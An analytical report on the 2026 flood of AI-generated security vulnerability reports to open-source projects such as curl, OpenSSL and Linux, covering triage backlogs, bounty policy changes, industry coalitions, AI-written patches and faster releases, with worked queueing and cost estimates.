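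Among the September audit findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings when deciding which reports to handle first could postpone very few of them.

Garrity also reports that the 442 credited vulnerabilities are about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. The low rate of exploitation could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them before attackers could exploit them, which is the purpose of reporting flaws privately.

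### OpenSSL, Linux and curl

Anthropic's reports average only between seven and eight per project, but maintainers of important projects also get reports from many other bug hunters, who tend to choose the same projects.

OpenSSL staff write in Infosecurity Magazine that their security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70 a month at its peak. Over the past 12 months, OpenSSL received a little over 400 vulnerability reports, or about 34 a month, and 43 of them led to a published vulnerability. At that rate, seven or eight of 70 reports would lead to a published vulnerability, and staff would still have to assess the other 60 or more.

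Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes a note in which Linus Torvalds mentions duplicate reports on the Linux kernel's security list but gives no numbers for them. A duplicate takes less time than a new report if a maintainer can recognise it quickly. Suppose 60 out of 100 reports are duplicates, a new report takes four hours to assess, and matching a duplicate to an earlier report takes half an hour. The duplicates then add 30 hours to the 160 hours needed for the new reports. Duplicates take up much more time if two maintainers unknowingly investigate the same flaw.

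curl has published the most detail. In April, Stenberg put the rate of reports at about double that of 2025, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. Reports also come in bursts. According to *Daniel's week* of May 18, 2026, 18 arrived within 24 hours on a national holiday, as many as curl used to get in two months two years earlier. Stenberg predicted in April that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities during the year. By November 17, the team had already confirmed 81, Stenberg writes.

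When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Python, Git and Wireshark, said they were also seeing more and better reports. The poll was informal, and maintainers with too many reports may have been more likely to answer.

Companies with paid security teams have responded by releasing more fixes. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for an October talk, lists 127 security flaws fixed in Chrome in spring 2026, up from 30, and at least 52 in Apple's products, up from 20. Stenberg describes open-source projects as understaffed and underfunded, and predicts that their backlogs will grow.

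### From false reports to competent ones

Many of the junk reports that curl received in 2025 were entirely false. Stenberg's slides show one describing a nonexistent function, a crash that never happened and a debugging session that nobody had run. Good findings were already arriving too. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) reports on a talk in which Stenberg complained about the poor reports but acknowledged that AI tools sometimes found flaws other tools had missed.

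curl stopped paying bounties on February 1, 2026, and since March false reports have no longer been a problem there. By April, about 15% to 16% of its reports led to a confirmed vulnerability, at least as many as before AI reports became common. Better models and the end of the bounty may both have helped, and curl's experience can't separate the two.

False reports didn't stop everywhere at once. Help Net Security's May article quotes Jarom Brown of GitHub, whose team was still getting many reports without a proof or a realistic attack. Bug hunter Shubham Shah complained that companies had become much slower to review genuine reports, which discouraged experienced researchers from sending them.

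According to Stenberg's slides, each report to curl now takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. If a maintainer can reject a false report in 20 minutes but needs four hours for a plausible one, 100 false reports take about 33 hours and 100 plausible ones take 400. The plausible reports do far more good because some describe real flaws, but they may be harder for the same few volunteers to handle.

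After curl asked to join the programme for Anthropic's new scanner, it received an email on November 5 with 45 claimed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The maintainers reached an initial verdict on all of them within two weeks.

| curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
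| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 curl reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic's outside firms have confirmed. VulnCheck cites some of curl's early verdicts as a reason to doubt Anthropic's figure, but the disagreement is over how many of the problems are vulnerabilities. The firms' count includes bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Curl had also recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 reports it did not class as vulnerabilities might have qualified a year earlier.

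Other batches produced similar results. An earlier scan of curl with Mythos reported five vulnerabilities, and the team confirmed one. A Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl, probably with OpenAI's models, and delivered 22 issues. *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026 mentions one confirmed vulnerability among them so far. Together with the November batch, that makes seven confirmed vulnerabilities out of 72 reported issues, about the same share as at OpenSSL.

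Several of the 45 reports came with patches. A few patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. The completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code with a version that had the vulnerability the report described. Eleven of the bugs still had no fix on November 18, and nobody had yet analysed another 23 ordinary bugs from the same email.

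Stenberg is considering leaving the programme if the findings stay this trivial. He could then miss a serious flaw, because a maintainer can't tell in advance which batch will contain one. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner found curl's first high-severity flaw in three years.

Stenberg's slides also quote a calculation by the software company Contrast Security about a commercial application with 1.8 million lines of code. An AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, not including any fixes. The scan therefore cost about 9 cents per finding, and review would cost about $36 per finding.

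### How the queue grows

When a project receives more reports than it can handle, the backlog grows every month:

reports waiting = (reports received per month − reports handled per month) × months

wait for a new report = reports waiting ÷ reports handled per month

Consider a project that receives 70 reports a month, as OpenSSL does at its busiest, and handles 30, a number invented for the example.

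| After | Reports waiting | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 120 | 4 months |
| 6 months | 240 | 8 months |
| 12 months | 480 | 16 months |

After just over two months, a new report would wait longer than the 90 days finders usually allow for a fix. The finder could then publish the flaw before a maintainer had looked at the report.

Hiring enough people to handle 70 reports a month would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't shrink it. To clear 240 waiting reports within six months, the project would have to handle 110 a month, almost four times as many as before.

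These waits apply if maintainers take reports in the order they arrive. Taking the most serious ones first keeps the wait short for dangerous flaws and lengthens it for the rest. But somebody has to read a report to judge how serious it is, and finders' own ratings are often too high. At curl, Anthropic's model rated 44 of the 45 findings low and one medium, and the team still lowered most of those ratings.

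Delays can build up before a project reaches its limit. If reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a simple model from queueing theory gives:

average time from arrival to verdict = 1 ÷ (reports the team can handle per month − reports received per month)

A team that can handle 30 reports a month and receives 20 finishes each one an average of three days after it arrives. With 27 reports a month, the average rises to ten days, and with 29 it rises to a month. A burst like curl's 18 reports in a day does little harm to a team with time to spare, but a team near its limit may take months to recover. The model treats the team as one person who works on one report at a time, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact times.

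A large scan can create years of assessment work. At an assumed four hours each, Anthropic's 23,019 candidates in May would take 92,076 hours to assess, or about 46 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. They would take about six years at half an hour each, and 184 years at two working days each. The November total of 37,966 would take 76 years at four hours each.

Forty-six years of full-time work, spread evenly over 1,000 projects, comes to 92 hours per project. A full-time maintainer could do that in less than three weeks, but a volunteer with four hours a week would need 23 weeks. At $100 an hour, the whole job would cost about $9.2 million, more than twice the $4 million in cash that Anthropic donated to open-source organisations. Money might not be enough, because the work needs people who know each project's code, and new hires would need time to learn it. The estimate excludes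 the time needed to write and test fixes.

### From a fix to an installed update

According to Stenberg's slides, a confirmed flaw in curl is usually quick to fix. Most of the work is deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability, and there are more delays after the fix.

Users usually have to wait for the next release to get a fix. curl normally publishes a release about every eight weeks, and finished fixes accumulate in between. In June, 18 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for a release. Before the October 14 release, Stenberg (2026) counted 22, including the high-severity flaw that Anthropic's researcher had found. The team had confirmed that flaw within hours of receiving the report on September 15. It brought the release forward by two weeks, so users could get the fix 29 days after the report, but releasing even sooner might have broken something else.

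Preparing a release takes time from the same people who assess reports. A few days before a release in early September, the curl team had to stop assessing vulnerability reports, according to *Daniel's week* of September 5, 2026. That release included more than 300 bug fixes and ten published vulnerabilities.

Many companies install programs from Linux distributions, which rebuild the software for their own users, rather than directly from the projects that write it. Tuskira found that one flaw in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, can affect 18 or more of these rebuilt packages. Public vulnerability databases then have to list the flaw, and companies' scanning tools have to pick up the entry. Most companies begin serious work on a flaw only after a public advisory appears. On May 22, about 95% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported had no public advisory.

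Companies also test a patch before installing it, because a fix can break a program that depends on the old behaviour. For example, a stricter input check might reject messages that used to work. Tuskira estimates that this testing takes two to six weeks for ordinary packages, and that the whole process takes three to five months from the private report to an installed fix. Tuskira added up the usual length of each step rather than measuring how long Anthropic's findings took, and assumed a reasonably prompt maintainer. With the eight-month wait in the example above, the total would be close to a year.

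Companies can shorten their own part of the delay by working out which machines are at risk. Tuskira gives a hypothetical example of a company that runs 1,200 copies of the web server nginx, which has a critical flaw in an optional feature. Only three copies need an emergency update, because the rest don't use the feature, don't have the vulnerable settings, can't be reached from the internet or have other protection.

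Some users can't install the fix. Stenberg describes a call from a large US power company whose scanner had found an old, vulnerable copy of libcurl, curl's library for other programs, in a Windows system folder. The company wanted help updating it. Thousands of Windows applications use libcurl, and many install their own copy, built in their own way. Replacing that copy with a different version would probably crash the application. Only the application's developer can safely update the copy, so the power company first had to find out which application it belonged to.

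## Attempts to raise the rate of fixing

A project with more reports than it can assess can try to get fewer or better ones, share the sorting with other organisations, have AI write the fixes, or find more people. Companies, foundations and the US government tried all of these in 2026. By December, there was little public evidence that these efforts had sped up fixing. The clearest result came from Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses and reported fixing over 400 flaws in Java libraries.

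### Fewer and better reports

When curl stopped paying bounties in February, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for bounty programmes, to the code-hosting site GitHub. The project soon called the move a mistake and returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without payments (curl, 2026). On GitHub, the team couldn't mark false reports as invalid and publish them, label the AI-generated ones, or discuss a report without the sender seeing the discussion. A public record of bad reports helps a project judge which reporters deserve its attention.

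Curl doesn't seem to have lost many good reports by paying nothing for them. Reports became scarce in February, but their number and quality later rose, according to Help Net Security. However, nobody can count the researchers who stopped looking at curl because it didn't pay.

GitHub kept its bounties but raised its standards for reports. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub asks researchers for a working demonstration of what an attacker would gain, and tells them to check the output of AI tools before submitting it. The rules cover flaws in GitHub's own service. Reports in categories that GitHub has ruled out can lower the sender's reputation score on HackerOne, and minor findings that lead to a fix now earn merchandise instead of cash.

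A rule like this will exclude some real flaws, because proving a flaw can be harder than noticing it. The Codex version of AnyPoC proved only 26 of 48 real bugs reported by outsiders. But an overloaded project may still confirm more real flaws with the rule than without it. Suppose a team receives 70 reports a month, eight of them genuine, and can assess 30. If it picks reports at random, it will reach three or four of the genuine ones. A rule that keeps out 45 false reports and two genuine ones leaves 23, so the team can assess them all and confirm six. A team that could assess all 70 would confirm two fewer with the rule.

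Google's experience suggests that asking for proof isn't always enough. Its open-source reward programme pays for reports of flaws in software that Google releases, such as the programming language Go. In March, CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that the programme would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but in the statement it quoted, Google only demanded stronger proof. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities (flaws in the software itself) through this programme. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), the company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It gave no numbers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, points out that Google had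 spent much of the year praising AI for making bug hunting more productive.

Requiring proof saves little time if a person still has to open each report and test the proof. Dropping the reward may discourage careless reports more effectively, but curl's and Google's programmes differ in too many ways for their results to show whether it does.

Google's pause could lose more genuine reports than the other changes. Google still accepts some reports through its programme for cloud products, and has promised an update in early 2027. It directs other researchers to its remaining bounty programmes or to a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Paying for patches rewards work that is in shorter supply. However, a researcher who can find a flaw but not repair it may now have no reason to report it.

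Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* says Google expects its total rewards to rise in 2026 and now prefers short reports containing an input that reproduces the bug. Google's own tools can then explain the bug and suggest a fix, but few volunteer projects have such tools.

Shubham Shah, the bug hunter who complained about slow reviews, also told Help Net Security that some programmes can't tell a researcher with a ten-year record from one with no credibility. Shah said they didn't expect to keep sending those programmes original research. Experienced researchers may move to private work or invitation-only bounties, leaving open programmes with a worse mix of reports.

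Finders can also spread out their reports, as some maintainers have asked Anthropic to do. This doesn't reduce the number of flaws waiting to be fixed, but keeps some of them with the finder. Suppose a finder has 100 flaws in a project whose maintainers can fix ten a month. Sending ten a month, most serious first, wouldn't initially delay the fixes compared with sending all 100 at once. But if each unreported flaw has a 5% chance per month of turning up in another search, other people will find about 20 of the 100 before the maintainers hear of them. Maintainers also can't warn users about a flaw they don't know about, or advise them to switch off the affected feature.

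### Clearing houses and coalitions

In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks AI-generated vulnerability reports and merges duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that meet the government's standards then open a case in VINCE, an existing system for coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE. Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary.

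Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the center doesn't have the money for enough analysts. Reports could therefore wait there for weeks or months before reaching a maintainer. She also warns that a central store of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for attackers. Dan Lorenc, the head of the software security company Chainguard, expects most people who find bugs to keep reporting them directly to the projects.

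Lorenc sees more value in government help after a fix exists. The government can tell power companies and hospitals which flaws matter to them and what to do, including when they run industrial systems that they can't patch. But someone at those organizations must have time to act on the advice. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, a critic, Krell, objects that "coordination does not create the engineers" needed to install fixes. Federal agencies already miss mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

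The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects, announced the Akrites initiative in June with 19 founding members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A shared response team is meant to coordinate reports and fixes with maintainers, so that each project deals with one partner instead of many. Where an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites says it will act as "maintainer of last resort" and repair the latest version. This could get bugs fixed in abandoned packages, which sorting reports alone would not do.

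IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat run Lightwell mainly for businesses that can't easily move to the newest version of a software package. When a customer reports a flaw, Red Hat's engineers assess it, write a fix for the version the customer uses, and coordinate with the original project. According to Infosecurity Magazine, members of Chainguard's Athena coalition pool flaws they have found with AI. Chainguard prepares repaired versions that members can install before the flaws become public, and security companies add their own protections. The coalition then coordinates disclosure to the original projects.

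| Scheme | Who provides the money or labour | Results made public |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | US government, from existing resources | has begun to take in and rank reports |
| Akrites | a Linux Foundation fund, plus money and engineers from members | none yet |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat, which committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers | over 400 previously unknown flaws fixed |
| Athena | Chainguard and its partners | over 40,000 vulnerabilities "processed" by early July |

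The White House (2026) says Gold Eagle works at a speed and scale "never seen before", but gives no figures for reports or patches. Akrites was due to start accepting reports in September (Poireault, 2026). Its *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* calls the project the largest coordinated effort of its kind in history, but Akrites doesn't appear to have published a count of fixes.

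Lightwell's result is the most substantial. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports 400 fixes in widely used Java libraries between June and October, roughly 100 a month. Known fixes for Anthropic's findings have appeared at about the same rate since May, across hundreds of projects. It is unclear how many of Red Hat's fixes have reached the libraries' public versions, where they would also benefit people who aren't customers.

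Athena's figure of 40,000 processed findings is much harder to interpret. Checking that many by hand, at half an hour each, would take ten years of full-time work, and Chainguard announced the figure within weeks of launching the coalition. "Processed" therefore probably means that software sorted most of them. Members can gain some protection before anyone writes a patch. Akamai, which sells web firewalls, tested flaws that Chainguard had shared and found that its existing rules covered every relevant attack for which it had a usable proof. Blocking attacks with a firewall takes no time from maintainers, but Akamai's rules protect only its customers.

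### Repairs written by AI

An AI repair usually starts with a bug report and an input that triggers the flaw. An agent reads the faulty and surrounding code, writes a change and rebuilds the program. The harness then reruns the triggering input to check whether the flaw is gone, and runs the project's own tests to check whether the change broke anything else. Some systems also fuzz the repaired program or have another model review the change. If a check fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again.

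A patch can pass these checks and still be wrong. Lu and Chen's toy program copies n bytes into an eight-byte buffer and crashes on an input with n = 9. At least four changes would stop that crash.

| Change | Effect on other messages |
|---|---|
| Reject messages in this mode with n above eight | correct, if valid messages never contain more than eight bytes |
| Enlarge the space to 16 bytes | the program still writes past the end when n is 17 or more |
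| Copy only the first eight bytes | the program silently loses the rest of a longer message |
| Reject every message in this mode | ordinary messages stop working |

Fuzzing would probably expose the enlarged space. The project's tests would catch the last change if they included an ordinary message in this mode. But neither would necessarily reveal the lost data, because the program doesn't crash and the tests may never check a longer message. To notice the loss, a reviewer has to know what the message format allows. For the same reason, experts rejected many of Claude Code's DARPA contest patches that had passed every automatic test.

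Whether an imperfect patch saves time depends on how hard the flaw is to fix. Suppose a maintainer needs w hours to write a fix and v hours to review an AI's patch, and a share a of the patches are acceptable. If the maintainer has to start again after a bad patch:

average time with an AI patch = v + (1 − a) × w

An AI patch saves time on average only when reviewing it takes less time than writing the fix by hand multiplied by the patch's chance of being correct. At Claude Code's 52% success rate on the contest's flaws, a patch that takes an hour to review would cut the average time for a four-hour fix to 2.9 hours. If the fix takes only an hour to write and the patch takes 40 minutes to review, using the patch would add about nine minutes on average. AI repairs should therefore help less at a project like curl, where most confirmed flaws are quick to fix, than in code that nobody understands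 well.

Public evidence on how often maintainers accept AI patches is thin. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) cites Google's claim that its repair agent CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, or about 12 a month, some in projects with up to 4.5 million lines of code. The claim shows that an agent can work on very large programs, but it gives no acceptance rate because it omits the number of patches that maintainers rejected or rewrote. The patches that curl received with Anthropic's November batch were of mixed quality.

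TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* mentions reports that most AI-suggested repairs caused more problems than they solved, but it doesn't name those reports, so the claim is weak evidence. The article mainly covers a talk by IBM's Jamie Thomas, who wants AI to filter duplicates, judge severity and suggest fixes for maintainers. IBM sells such help through Lightwell. Zorz also describes an article by six authors for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They agree that AI code may improve but stress that a person still has to assess the extra volume.

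### Embargoes and faster releases

Coordinated disclosure keeps a flaw secret, or under embargo, until a fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents weaken embargoes. Open-source projects do much of their work in public, so clues about a flaw can appear before the official announcement. Madhavapeddy argues that agents can turn these clues into working attacks, so projects need to patch and release faster.

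The argument is plausible because embargoes relied partly on few people having the skill and time to interpret whatever clues were visible, and AI reduces how much of each is needed. The large-scale attacks on WordPress within two days of its July fix show how fast attackers can act, but they came after the release, so they aren't direct evidence about embargoes. The security firm Mandiant, cited by Cybersecurity Dive, found that exploits now appear an average of seven days before patches. That isn't direct evidence either, because some of those attackers probably found the flaws without any public clue.

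Keeping more of the work private has drawbacks. The curl project complained in February that GitHub doesn't run automatic tests in the private copies of a project where maintainers can prepare a secret fix. A team working there may have to choose between secrecy and proper testing. Sharing a secret with more organisations also makes a leak more likely. If each of 24 members of a coalition had a 1% chance of leaking a flaw, the chance of at least one leak would be 21%.

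Faster releases help most when users install them promptly. If a project releases every eight weeks, a finished fix waits four weeks on average. If a clue to the bug becomes public when the fix is finished, a company that takes 55 days to install updates, the average Unit 42 reports, will be exposed for about 83 days. Weekly releases would reduce that to about 59 days. For a user who installs updates the next day, they would cut exposure from 29 days to less than five. JPMorganChase, a founding member of Akrites, wants Akrites to judge its success by how many systems have the patch rather than how many patches exist.

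Releasing quickly also leaves less time to catch regressions, the new faults that a change introduces. Suppose a flaw gives attackers a 0.5% chance per day of causing a company $1 million in damage. Getting the fix three weeks earlier saves about $105,000 on average. If skipping some tests adds a 5% chance of a failure that costs $200,000, the expected loss is $10,000, so the early release is worthwhile. If the flaw could cause only $20,000 in damage, the early fix would save $2,100, which is less than the expected loss. It therefore makes sense to hurry serious fixes and let minor ones wait for the normal release, much as curl did in October.

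A release that contains only the security fix is easier to test than one with hundreds of other changes. But someone has to prepare it for each old version still in use, which also takes skill. Lightwell charges some customers for this work.

### More people to do the work

Rules that require proof with a report, and the removal of duplicates, free up maintainers' time. Pauses and paced disclosure mostly change where reports wait, and a clearing house with too few analysts would do the same. Lightwell's engineers add capacity, and Akrites' response team would too if members supply the staff they have promised. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other funders.

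At $100 an hour, $12.5 million would pay for about 62 years of full-time expert work, but assessing Anthropic's candidates alone would take 76 years at four hours each. The grants also have other purposes, so only part of the money will pay for triage.

When the grants were announced, the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that funding alone wouldn't solve the problem, but that the Open Source Security Foundation has the resources to help maintainers process reports, according to ITOps Times. New reviewers can take over simple tasks such as matching duplicates almost immediately, but the people best able to train them for harder tasks are the maintainers who are already behind.

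Short-term funding makes it hard to justify training new reviewers. The $12.5 million would come to about $18,400 for each of the 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November, enough for less than five weeks of full-time work. A new reviewer might spend most of that time learning the code. DARPA's follow-on programme paid the teams that found flaws, but did nothing to keep a reviewer at a project after the prizes ended. Regular funding would let maintainers train someone who would still be there for the next batch of reports.
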